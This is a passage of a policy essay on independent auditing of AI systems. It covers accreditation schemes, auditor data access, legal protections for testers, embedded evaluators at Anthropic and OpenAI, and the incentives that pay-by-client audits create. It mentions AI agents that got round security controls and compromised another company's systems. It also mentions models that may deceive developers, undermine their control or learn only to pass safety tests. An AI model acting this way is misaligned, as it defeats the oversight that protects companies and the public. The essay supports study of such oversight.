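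The EU's AI Act has the most developed approval system. Member states approve organisations, called notified bodies, to check certain high-risk AI systems before they go on sale. A notified body must be a legal entity with qualified staff, secure systems and liability insurance, and it can't help design or sell the products it checks or advise their makers. Applicants usually submit a certificate from the national accreditation body. Other member states and the European Commission can object to an approval, and the Commission publishes a list of approved bodies and what each one may check.

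Under the Act, a member state can restrict, suspend or withdraw a notified body's approval. After a withdrawal, certificates that the body issued properly can stay valid for nine months if the authorities confirm that the systems pose no risk and another notified body takes responsibility for them.

A university or non-profit could become a notified body if it met the requirements, but an individual reporter could not. More importantly, makers of most hiring and lending tools may assess their own products. Notified bodies mainly check some biometric systems and AI in products that already need outside approval, such as many medical devices. The EU's strictest rules on auditors therefore do nothing to relieve the shortage of inspectors where it is worst.

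For the most capable general-purpose models, the EU relies on a voluntary code of practice that its AI Office oversees. Developers that sign the code agree to use independent outside evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find anyone suitable. Evaluators need expertise in the risk concerned, experience of testing models and good information security, but they don't need a certificate, so the developer is the first to judge who is qualified. The AI Office can also appoint its own independent experts to evaluate a model.

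The British government's *Trusted Third-Party AI Assurance Roadmap* (2025) considered certifying professionals, certifying audit methods and accrediting firms. It chose professional certification as the first step and proposed a group of industry and professional bodies to write a code of ethics and a skills framework. A personal credential could suit a programmer at a newsroom or a small charity, who could keep it after changing jobs, but it does not show that their employer is independent.

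*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Miles Brundage and colleagues, proposes accrediting auditors in tiers. It also defines four levels of assurance for audits of frontier developers. The lowest comes from short reviews with limited access. The highest, which nobody can yet achieve, would give confidence even if the company tried to deceive the auditor.

Tiered accreditation could help with both the shortage of experts and the cost of entry. A small non-profit might qualify for simpler audits without hiring the security specialists that harder ones require. But a company could choose an auditor from the lowest tier and advertise the result as an accredited audit, so the public would need to see the auditor's tier as well as its name.

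### Schemes that leave qualifications open

Some recent American plans, including the White House accord of 29 September 2026, call for outside auditors without settling who is qualified. The SI Force's deadline for hiring external auditors falls a year before California's criteria for IVOs are due, so developers will have to choose auditors before any state has designated one.

Anthropic's position on licensing has varied. In June 2026 it published a framework that would require developers to use qualified independent evaluators and suggested exploring a licensing system for them, according to the Assembly committee's analysis. In October 2026, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the company had since circulated a draft federal bill in Congress that would not require evaluators to be licensed. The FRONTIER Act would have the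 Commerce Department license IVOs.

Not specifying what qualifications auditors need lets audits begin quickly and avoids excluding small groups, which helps while experts are scarce. But if nobody else decides who is competent, the company that hires the auditor does, and a non-profit gains little from being eligible if no company wants to hire it.

| Scheme | Who may qualify | How anyone checks competence |
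|---|---|---|
| California's register (AB 1405) | People and organisations that assess AI for someone else, including non-profits and law firms | No test at entry, though the agency may add standards |
| California's IVOs (SB 813) | The same, with non-profits and academic institutions named | State criteria, due by 2028 |
| Virginia (HB 797) | Undecided | The law ordered a study of licensing |
| EU notified bodies | Legal entities independent of the makers they check | A national authority assesses them |
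| EU code of practice | Outside evaluators with relevant expertise and good security | The developer judges first, under the AI Office's supervision |
| UK roadmap | Individual professionals, as a first step | A planned skills framework and certification |
| *Frontier AI Auditing* | Auditors of frontier developers | Accreditation in tiers |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Organisations with a federal licence | The Commerce Department would set the rules |
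| White House accord | Left open | No set qualifications |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Evaluators, without a licence | No licensing test |

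## What auditors may see and what protects them

What auditors can find depends on their access, however well qualified they are. An auditor may only need to submit applications and read the scores to check a hiring tool for sex bias, but needs the company's internal records to learn whether the developer knew about the bias. Raji and colleagues wanted accreditation to lead to this kind of access. But laws granting access have mostly favoured academics, and outsiders have had their deepest access to frontier models through voluntary agreements.

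### Levels of access

*Addressing the Regulatory Gap* (Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes black-box access, where an auditor can only query a system and observe its outputs, from white-box access to its inner workings. In practice, auditors also use public material, company records and interviews.

| Access | What the auditor sees | A question it can answer | A question it leaves open |
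|---|---|---|---|
| Public outputs | Ads, rankings, published test results | Do men and women see different job ads? | What would change the result? |
| Queries | Responses to inputs the auditor chooses | Does the tool score identical CVs differently by sex? | Did the company know? |
| Internal documents and logs | Test results, incident reports, records of real use | How many applicants did a known fault affect? | Are the records complete? |
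| Staff | Explanations from people who built or run the system | Why did the company drop a planned test? | Are the explanations accurate? |
| Model internals | Code, training data and weights, the learned numbers that determine a model's behaviour | Which part of the training data made the tool mark down career breaks? | How do employers use the scores? |

Auditors with more technical access can't always answer more questions. Reporters who had Rotterdam's welfare-fraud model couldn't calculate its false positive rate, but ProPublica calculated that rate for COMPAS from public records.

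Queries are weak evidence that a rare fault doesn't exist. If a chatbot gives a dangerous answer with probability p, the number of queries an auditor needs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one is roughly:

n = 3 ÷ p

For a fault that occurs once in a million answers, that is three million queries. If the public sent the chatbot a billion queries a day, the fault would occur about 1,000 times a day. Someone who knew what to search for could find it much faster in the company's logs.

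Testing a finished model also comes too late to catch some risks. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), by Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive their developers, argues that a model can cause serious harm inside the company long before its release, and that the risk depends partly on the company's controls. Its example is the Hugging Face incident, in which hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents got round security controls and compromised another company's systems. Apollo says the problem arose too early in development for a test of the final model to catch it. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it wants to work inside AI companies, but its point about timing is sound.

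Auditors of frontier models have gradually gained more access. For a 2025 review of an Anthropic risk report, METR received existing internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave it access to their most capable internal models and the raw reasoning text those models write before answering.

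### Mediated access, step by step

Mediated access lets an auditor test a system through a controlled channel without taking a copy of it. For a hiring tool, it might work like this:

1. The auditor submits a question and a test plan, such as a comparison of scores for men and women with similar CVs.
2. A gatekeeper, perhaps a regulator or an accrediting body, checks the auditor's security and whether the plan needs the data it asks for.
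3. The company loads the tool and past applications into a secure computing environment. It also records a cryptographic fingerprint of the software, so that someone can later confirm that it matches the version employers use.
4. The auditor writes code that runs inside the environment, which logs every query.
5. A reviewer checks the results for personal data and trade secrets before releasing them.
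6. The auditor publishes the results, and the original data stays where it was.

Even averages can reveal private facts. If the average score of 101 applicants is 60, and the average without one woman is 59.8, her score must be 80. The environment can prevent this by refusing queries about groups that differ by only a few people, or by adding small random errors to the results. Those errors make little difference to an average over 10,000 applicants, but they can hide a disparity that affects 30 people.

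Who runs the environment matters as much as how secure it is. A company that runs it can read the auditor's queries and learn what the auditor suspects. It could also supply a cleaned-up dataset, which a fingerprint of the software wouldn't reveal. An independent host would keep the queries from the company, and checking a random sample of the records against employers' own files would help detect a cleaned-up dataset.

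### Why access laws began with academics

Universities already have procedures that legislators can rely on. An ethics board reviews studies that involve people, an IT department can store sensitive data, and a researcher who misuses data can lose their job. A regulator can also hold the university responsible, which is harder to do with an informal group of volunteers.

These safeguards have gaps. Ethics boards mainly protect the people being studied and may know little about trade secrets. A university post also does not guarantee good conduct. Aleksandr Kogan, a Cambridge University psychologist, used an app to collect Facebook data on up to 87 million people and passed much of it to the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. He did this through a private company, beyond the university's control.

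A non-profit can also have an ethics board, secure computers and a contract with penalties. If those safeguards are what matter, the law could require them instead of a university post. Accreditation is one way to check that a group has them.

### Article 40 of the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) is the most important test of this idea. Article 40 gives researchers two ways to get data from online platforms and search engines that the European Commission has designated as very large, which generally means they have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

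| | Non-public data, Article 40(4) | Public data, Article 40(12) |
|---|---|---|
| Who may apply | Researchers affiliated to a research organisation | Researchers, including those at non-profit bodies |
| Who approves | The regulator in the country where the platform has its EU base | The platform, under the Commission's supervision |
| Purpose | To study systemic risks in the EU and what platforms do about them | To study systemic risks in the EU |
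| Free publication of results | Required | Not required |

Both routes require researchers to be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data and show that they need it. Systemic risks include the spread of illegal content and threats to elections, public health and fundamental rights such as non-discrimination.

Only researchers on the first route become "vetted researchers", and they hold that status for a specific project. EU law defines a research organisation as a university, institute or other body whose main goal is scientific research or education that includes research. It must either be non-profit, reinvest its profits in research, or have a public-interest mission that a member state recognises. A recital, which guides interpretation of the law, adds that the definition may include civil society organisations that do scientific research to support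 a public-interest mission.

Raji and colleagues were right about the Commission's 2020 proposal, which required vetted researchers to be affiliated with academic institutions, but not about the final law. The text adopted in October 2022 lets some non-profits apply for internal data and many more use public data. A group such as AlgorithmWatch has a reasonable case for access to internal data, while a campaign group that does occasional research probably doesn't.

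Article 40 doesn't mention journalists. A reporter at a non-profit newsroom might get public data for a study of systemic risk, but a commercial newspaper would struggle to show that it was independent of commercial interests. Neither could easily become a vetted researcher, because a newsroom's main goal is to report news. Reporters could still get results by partnering with a university.

The route to non-public data opened only on 29 October 2025, when the Commission's delegated act, a set of detailed rules, took effect. Platforms must publish an overview of the data they hold, and researchers apply through an EU portal. The national regulator has 80 working days to decide whether to send the platform a formal request, so a person who applied on the first day might have waited until late February 2026 for a decision. The platform then has 15 days to object that it doesn't have the data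 or that sharing it would endanger security or trade secrets. If it objects, it must propose an alternative, and the regulator decides.

Platforms have obstructed researchers' access to public data. In October 2025 the Commission reached the preliminary view that Meta and TikTok had made this access too burdensome. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million for three breaches of the DSA, including terms that banned eligible researchers from scraping public data. That breach had lasted for years by then, so a legal right to data may be of little use to a researcher who needs the data before an election.

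### The gap in the AI Act

The DSA covers social networks and online shops, but not the software an employer uses to rank applicants or a bank uses to assess borrowers. That software falls under the EU's AI Act. Hartmann and colleagues point out that the AI Act gives neither researchers nor civil society a right to data or models. They argue that the EU therefore has companies and authorities check systems against rules, without enough independent oversight to find harms the rules miss. They want the AI Act amended to give outsiders this access, at least for high-risk systems. They also want the DSA's data access extended to investigative journalists and more non-profits.

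The AI Act lets public authorities demand a high-risk system's documentation and training data and, under stricter conditions, its source code. Anyone can complain to these authorities about a suspected breach of the Act. But a group that complains has no right to see what the authority finds, and it may need evidence from inside the system to make a convincing complaint.

Extending Article 40 to the AI Act would be complicated. A few dozen large platforms can employ staff to handle data requests, but a hiring tool may come from a company of 20 people. The EU could limit requests to tools that process, say, more than 100,000 people a year. The rule would also have to cover employers, because the developer may not hold the applicants' records.

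### Legal risk for people who test without permission

Outsiders with no right of access can still collect data themselves, but companies sometimes try to stop them. Consumer Reports' *Opening Black Boxes* identifies hacking laws, copyright and terms of service as obstacles to public-interest audits. The threat of a lawsuit alone can stop a group that can't afford to go to court.

Researchers at New York University built a browser extension called Ad Observer, which let volunteers donate copies of the political ads they saw on Facebook. Facebook told the researchers to stop in October 2020, shortly before the US presidential election. In August 2021 it disabled their accounts, which also cut them off from its own research tools. The company said it had to protect users' privacy under an agreement with the Federal Trade Commission. An FTC official replied that the agreement did not bar Facebook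 from making exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest. Facebook also argued that the extension collected data about advertisers who had not consented, though those advertisers had paid to show political messages to the public.

AlgorithmWatch ran a similar project on Instagram, which Facebook also owns. About 1,500 volunteers installed an extension that recorded their feeds, and the results suggested that Instagram favoured pictures showing bare skin. In May 2021 Facebook told the group that the project broke its terms and collected data from people who hadn't consented. AlgorithmWatch, a small organisation with far less money than Facebook, feared a lawsuit, so it ended the project that July and deleted the data. Facebook denied threatening to sue.

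American courts have reduced auditors' risk of prosecution. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation or to exceed authorised access. In Sandvig v. Barr, academics wanted to test job sites for discrimination by creating fictitious accounts, which the sites' terms forbade. A federal court in Washington ruled in March 2020 that breaking a public website's terms was not a crime under the Act, though other courts don't have to follow that ruling.

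The Supreme Court narrowed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in Van Buren v. United States (2021). A police sergeant had taken money to look up a licence plate in a police database. The court held, by six votes to three, that he hadn't exceeded authorised access, because he was entitled to use the database even though he misused it. It compared access to a gate that is either up or down, but left open whether a contract can close the gate or only a technical barrier such as a password can. An auditor who gets round a block therefore still faces some risk.

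Neither case prevents a company from suing for breach of contract or closing an auditor's account. The data company hiQ won an appeals court ruling in 2022 that scraping public LinkedIn profiles probably wasn't hacking, but a lower court later found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's terms. X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit that had reported on hate speech on the platform. A judge dismissed the case in March 2024 and wrote that X was trying to punish the group for its speech, but the group still had to pay for its legal defense.

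### Safe harbours

A safe harbour is a legal or contractual promise not to take action against people who test a system in good faith and within set rules. The rules might require testers to use only their own accounts or those of volunteers, collect as little personal data as possible and tell the company about dangerous flaws before publishing them. Consumer Reports recommends safe harbours for some good-faith audits, along with changes to hacking and copyright laws.

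The United States protects auditors only partially. Since 2022, the Justice Department has had a policy of not prosecuting good-faith security research under the hacking law. Testing for bias may not count as security research, and the policy doesn't bind private companies. In October 2024, the US Copyright Office declined to recommend exempting research into bias and other flaws in AI from the rules against bypassing digital locks, partly because it thought other obstacles mattered more. Senators have introduced versions of the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, which would protect researchers and journalists who collect platform data responsibly, but Congress has not passed it.

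*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) asked AI companies to make two promises. A legal safe harbour would rule out lawsuits over good-faith testing. A technical one would protect testers from account suspensions, with independent reviewers deciding who qualifies. The technical promise is important because tests of a model's safeguards often look like misuse. An automated system can't easily distinguish a researcher's hundred requests for bomb-making instructions from a malicious user's.

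A safe harbour would probably be the easiest reform for groups that test public products, since they mainly need companies to leave them alone. It would do little to help outsiders get access to hiring tools. Protection should depend on how auditors behave, because a safe harbour only for accredited auditors would exclude the small groups that most fear a lawsuit.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic

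The most extensive access in late 2026 came from companies that invited evaluators to work inside them. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR had begun to receive "employee-like access". Anthropic can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it could help malicious actors or competitors, so it wants evaluators to understand its systems nearly as well as it does. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026), the six METR staff can publish their findings without an Anthropic veto.

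The first major result was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on computing power, staff numbers and AI use. The work took roughly 140 staff-days, far fewer than the 960 assumed earlier for a full set of threat tests, but METR was answering a narrower question.

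METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice its earlier rate on well-specified tasks, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Readers can't check most of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions and identify which conclusions depended on the redacted evidence.

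Accounts differ on what Anthropic could redact. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that it could redact certain sensitive findings, but METR wrote that it could redact any non-public information in the assessment. Under METR's description, a company could remove almost everything an evaluator learned only through inside access.

An earlier review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), had worse formal terms. Anthropic could have vetoed the whole publication, but it redacted nothing. The three METR reviewers had worked only from the company's internal risk report, so they had less confidential evidence to reveal. Deeper access can therefore make an auditor better informed but the auditor's report harder for the public to check.

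The business committee of the British House of Commons asked for the unredacted assessment, but Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland refused on 4 December. White (2026) accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work" and called this a trade-off that the company is still assessing.

### Four assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September 2026 that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access", but the agreements that followed are narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The table compares their terms with those METR has at Anthropic.

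| Evaluator | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Internal tools, data and staff, at a level similar to an employee's | No veto, but Anthropic could redact non-public information |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems and approved staff | Two reports; OpenAI may request redactions of confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
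| METR at OpenAI | Samples of model versions, outputs and monitoring records from one large training run | OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models, selected internal tests and many transcripts | OpenAI may request redactions; no published results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Model internals | Some findings published, but mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

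Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the largest team, with six people working for four months. The team will study whether training encourages models to undermine their developers' control, and whether anyone would notice. METR's work covers OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results. METR can set its own priorities within that run.

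The most serious restriction may be on conversations with staff. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion. Such an employee couldn't discuss a problem with Apollo without the company's knowledge. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of an AI safety research group, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other staff and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

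Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo establishes it independently. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo explaining that it is allowed to say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something and how this limits its conclusions. The rule guards against publishing one employee's misunderstanding as fact, but it gives OpenAI some control over evidence that may exist only in people's memories.

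Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. For six weeks from early December, Transluce's staff will examine how well OpenAI's tests detect deception and similar behaviour. They can study at least one internal-only model but can't publish results about it. Internal use is one of the main reasons to put evaluators inside a company, so this restriction leaves a large gap in what the public will learn. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the full report, and Transluce will publish a list of the access it requested and what OpenAI refused.

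Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements because OpenAI made them voluntarily, but concludes that they don't fulfill Altman's promise. Both judgments seem fair. The evaluators can at least explain how the restrictions affected their work, which a consultant under an ordinary non-disclosure agreement often can't.

### California's ASSURE Act

A bill introduced on 7 December 2026 would make this kind of access a legal duty in California. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *The AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement (ASSURE) Act* (2026) describes the bill, AB 1, which would strengthen the state's 2025 frontier AI law. The state would assign evaluators to work inside large frontier developers, meaning those that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier research and development. A developer could then no longer withdraw an invitation to an evaluator whose findings it disliked.

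The bill would also require frontier developers to assess catastrophic risks before they use a model internally. They would have to report critical safety incidents within 24 hours, or within one hour if lives were at imminent risk. The state's emergency services office could order a company to contain an incident or disclose information about it. Stronger whistleblower protections could make employees more willing to talk to evaluators.

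California's attorney general is a co-sponsor of AB 1 and the speaker of the assembly is a co-author, according to Mowshowitz's *RTFB* (2026). Federal legislation could still block the bill. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* reports that the discussion draft of the Great American AI Act would override state laws on model development for three years. The three main federal proposals that Hashim and colleagues compared in December would leave stronger state laws in place. AB 1 covers only frontier developers, so it would not give auditors access to ordinary hiring tools.

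### Whether access produces sound evidence

Some critics think the science of testing AI systems lags behind the demand for access. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Companies report good results on tests of their models' behaviour, but training may only have taught the models to pass those tests. An auditor can verify that a developer ran a test correctly without learning whether the test measures the right thing. EconoTimes reported that Irene Solaiman, policy chief of the AI company Hugging Face, said evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

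METR's assessment of Anthropic supports this criticism. Even with internal data, METR would not have been surprised if the true rate of improvement were 1.3 times or three times the earlier rate. It found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another team might have read it differently, but the redactions prevent other teams from examining it.

Access revealed a difference between Anthropic's public and private accounts that outsiders could not have found. In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the company's private report put the central estimate just below two and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers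 better than "less than two". Finding this difference took an independent reviewer who could compare the two documents, not a mature science of AI risk.

The criticism therefore applies most to forecasts and broad judgments that a model is safe, and less to factual questions, such as whether a company ran a promised test, left out a bad result or used a model before assessing it. Researchers will also find it hard to develop better methods if they can study only finished products. Cotra's main remedy is to publish more of the evidence. Where a company has a good reason to withhold some of it, a second evaluator with the same access could repeat the analysis and publish whether it reached the same conclusion.

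### Security, privacy and tiers

Every additional organisation with access is another target for thieves. METR (2026) reported that in March 2026 attackers stole a key that let them use public AI models at METR's expense, and that in May they probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data. METR believes they obtained no sensitive information but considered both incidents near-misses.

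The risk of a breach grows with the number of auditors. Suppose ten organisations each hold a copy of a frontier model's weights, and each has a 2% chance of a serious breach within a year. If the risks are independent, there is an 18% chance that at least one will be breached. Anyone who stole the weights could run the model without the developer's safeguards, and the developer couldn't recall the stolen copy.

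Tiered access can greatly reduce this danger, because most auditors don't need their own copy of the model or data. A group testing a hiring tool could send queries remotely and receive only totals. An auditor who needs individual applicants' records could work in a secure environment. Evaluators who study a frontier model's internals could work on the developer's premises and devices, as OpenAI's assessors do. A thief who broke into the evaluators' offices might then find notes and draft reports, but not the model.

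Access tiers are less effective against leaks by people. An evaluator can remember a trade secret, and a transcript of a real conversation with a chatbot may identify the user even without a name. Background checks, contracts and limits on changing jobs can reduce these risks, although strict versions would exclude some small groups. But the developer already trusts its own employees, often hundreds or thousands of them, with the same material, so a team of six auditors adds relatively little risk.

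The more common problem may be that companies cite security to refuse access that would be safe. Article 40 of the DSA sensibly lets a platform object to a request and suggest a safer way to meet it, but leaves the decision to the regulator. Anthropic and OpenAI have largely kept that decision for themselves.

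## Who chooses and pays the auditor

A company that controls an auditor's access to its AI systems often chooses the auditor too, and may pay for the audit. An auditor who finds a serious fault must report it to a client who can hire someone else next year.

### A model of the auditor's incentive

Suppose a firm audits a hiring tool every year and discovers that the tool discriminates against women. If the firm's owners care only about money, they will report the fault only if hiding it would cost them more on average:

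d × P > r × V

Here d is the chance that someone discovers the hidden fault, and P is the penalty the firm would then suffer, including fines and lost clients. The variable r is the chance that the firm loses this client by reporting the fault, and V is the profit it expects from the client in future years.

In an illustrative case, the client pays the firm $110,000 a year for work that costs $60,000, so the firm makes a profit of $50,000. It expects to keep the client for four more years, which makes V $200,000. If there is a 60% chance that the client would replace an auditor who reported the fault, reporting it costs the firm $120,000 on average. If hiding the fault carries a 5% chance of a $1 million penalty, hiding it costs $50,000 on average, so the owners don't report it.

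A ban on fees that depend on the result, like the one in California's SB 813, wouldn't change this calculation, because the owners worry about next year's contract. Selling the client other services makes the problem worse. If the firm also earned $100,000 a year from consulting for the client, V would rise to $600,000 and reporting would cost $360,000. The chance of discovery would then have to exceed 36% for reporting to be the more profitable choice, compared with 12% without the consulting.

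Reformers have proposed three main remedies. The first is random assignment, in which an outside body draws the auditor each year. Reporting a fault then costs the audit firm nothing, and a reputation for leniency no longer attracts clients. But the audit firm's owners could save $60,000 by skipping the tests, more than the $50,000 they risk. A client could also offer them a bribe of more than $50,000.

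Under central payment, a common fund pays the auditor. The client can't withhold the fee or bargain it down, and the fund can set a fee that covers the work. But if the client chooses the auditor, the firm still stands to lose $120,000 by reporting the fault.

Re-checks raise d, the chance of discovery. If a second team repeats one audit in five and always finds the fault, d rises from 5% to 24%, because the chance that the fault stays hidden falls to 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76. Hiding the fault then costs $240,000 on average. A re-check would also expose a firm that had invented its results.

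| Arrangement | Average cost of reporting | Average cost of hiding | What the owners do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client chooses and pays | $120,000 | $50,000 | Hide the fault |
| Central fund pays, client still chooses | $120,000 | $50,000 | Hide the fault |
| Random assignment only | $0 | $50,000 | Report a fault they know about, but save money by not looking |
| Client chooses and pays, with re-checks | $120,000 | $240,000 | Report the fault |
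| All three remedies | $0 | $240,000 | Do the tests and report the fault |

Re-checks look sufficient in this example only because the penalty is so large. If the penalty were $400,000, hiding the fault would cost $96,000 on average, and a firm that depended on the client would hide it again. Real auditors also have consciences, so some would report the fault even if they lost money by doing so.

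### The Gujarat experiment

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested these remedies together in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, a court-ordered scheme had required highly polluting plants to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visited three times, measured air and water pollution, and sent a report to the plant and the state regulator.

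The scheme already had accreditation and rotation. The regulator certified audit teams every two years, team members needed relevant degrees, and no firm could audit a plant for more than three years in a row. An auditor that filed false reports could lose its certification. Even so, regulators, auditors and plants all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, but the researchers estimated that a proper one cost about 40,000 rupees ($800) at a typical textile plant, so many auditors were evidently skipping some measurements.

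The experiment covered 473 plants, mostly textile factories, around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for new rules, which ran for two years:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
2. A central fund, which the researchers had raised for the study, paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees ($900).
3. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
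4. In the second year, the auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the re-checks. The most accurate half got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end, the colleges also re-checked some plants still under the old rules, without warning the auditors, so the researchers could compare the auditors' readings with independent ones in both groups.

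Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but the re-checks showed that 59% did. The auditors had reported suspiciously many readings just below the limit, low enough to satisfy the regulator but not so low as to look implausible.

| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Particle readings that auditors put at 75–100% of the limit | 73% | 39% |
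| Particle readings in that range according to re-checks | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants that auditors falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |

The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both sets of rules, and these firms reported more pollution at the plants under the new rules, so the improvement didn't come from hiring more honest firms.

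About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules. Most of the reduction was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants. The regulator saved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for plants far above the limit, so their owners had the most to fear from an honest report.

The effect on pollution is less certain than the effect on honesty. A few extremely dirty plants under the old rules account for part of the difference in pollution, and limiting their influence reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. The fall in air pollution was not statistically significant, and neither was the increase of less than three percentage points in the share of readings within the limit.

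### Why the experiment can't isolate one cause

The new rules matched auditors with plants in a new way, changed who paid them, greatly raised their fees and introduced a risk of re-checks, all at once. The experiment therefore shows that the package worked, but not which part was responsible. Testing every combination of the four parts would have split the plants into 16 groups of about 30, too few in each for reliable comparisons.

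Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when auditors' pay began to depend on accuracy. Auditors whose work had recently been re-checked also became more accurate at plants under the old rules, perhaps because they realised that re-checks could happen there too. But the researchers didn't randomise either comparison, so something else could explain the results.

Duflo and colleagues also expected the parts of the package to depend on one another. A higher fee achieves little if a plant can secretly pay the auditor more, and re-checks are weaker if plants still choose auditors known for leniency. Raji and colleagues overlook this when they cite the experiment as showing that audits were more accurate when paid for from a common pool of money distributed by the government. Payment was only one part of the package, and the money came from the study, not the government.

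The package could probably work for hiring tools, because a second team could run the same test applications through a stored copy of the tool and compare the scores. Frontier models would be harder, because two careful teams might disagree about how dangerous a model is. Paying auditors for accuracy could then encourage them to guess what the re-checkers would conclude. Random assignment also needs a reasonable number of auditors to choose from. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, but far fewer organisations can thoroughly test a frontier model.

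### Customer choice, side business and familiarity

Many American drivers take their cars to private garages for emissions tests. Raji and colleagues cite studies showing that drivers who can choose their inspector favour lenient ones and are significantly less likely to return to a garage that fails their car. An honest garage therefore loses business to its competitors, even if no driver asks for a false result.

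Garages with more opportunities to sell drivers other services were also more likely to pass cars that didn't meet the standards. Researchers have found similar patterns in other industries. Financial auditors did worse work for clients who seemed willing to buy other services from them later. Consultants who advised on chief executives' pay recommended higher salaries if they sold the company other services. But a study of expert reports for takeover targets found that such opportunities did not reduce the reports' quality.

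Duflo and colleagues cite a more direct test of whether it matters who pays. The study compared the credit ratings that two agencies gave the same companies, one agency paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the company-paid agency had more business at stake.

Familiarity can bias an auditor even when no money is at stake. The study of nearly 17,000 factory audits that linked training to more reported violations also found that auditors were more lenient at factories they had inspected before. Some researchers think that auditors who become deeply involved in a client's interests can't stay impartial even if they try. If so, heavier penalties may not help, because the auditors would sincerely believe what they report. This is a particular concern when evaluators work inside an AI company for months and share its offices, tools and meals.

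### Whether auditors should rotate

Rotation forces a company to change auditors after a set period, which limits both familiarity and the future fees at stake. In the model, an auditor in its last permitted year with a client has no future fees from that client to lose. But it may still want other companies to know that it is lenient. Gujarat's three-year limit did not prevent widespread false reporting.

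After the Enron scandal, three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission supported requiring American companies to change audit firms. Congress required them to change only the partner leading the audit. One study found few benefits from changing partners, but it also found that companies corrected more past accounts in the first two years after a change, which suggests that new partners noticed errors their predecessors had missed.

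The main drawback is lost knowledge. Raji and colleagues point out that an auditor might need a long time just to understand the data behind housing ads on a large platform. Studies of food inspection have similarly found that frequent contact with a business can improve inspectors' expertise but also make pressure and bribery more likely.

Rotation would therefore suit a standard bias test of a hiring tool better than a broad audit of a frontier developer. A developer's auditors could rotate gradually instead. If a team of six replaced its two longest-serving members each year, nobody would stay more than three years, and four people who already knew the company would remain after each change.

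### Audits that AI companies commission

The audits of HireVue and Pymetrics, which both sell hiring tools, show how a client can influence an audit without asking anyone to hide a fault. HireVue controlled the scope of ORCAA's audit and announced the results through its own public relations channels. Pymetrics helped its auditors frame their questions, in what they called a "cooperative audit".

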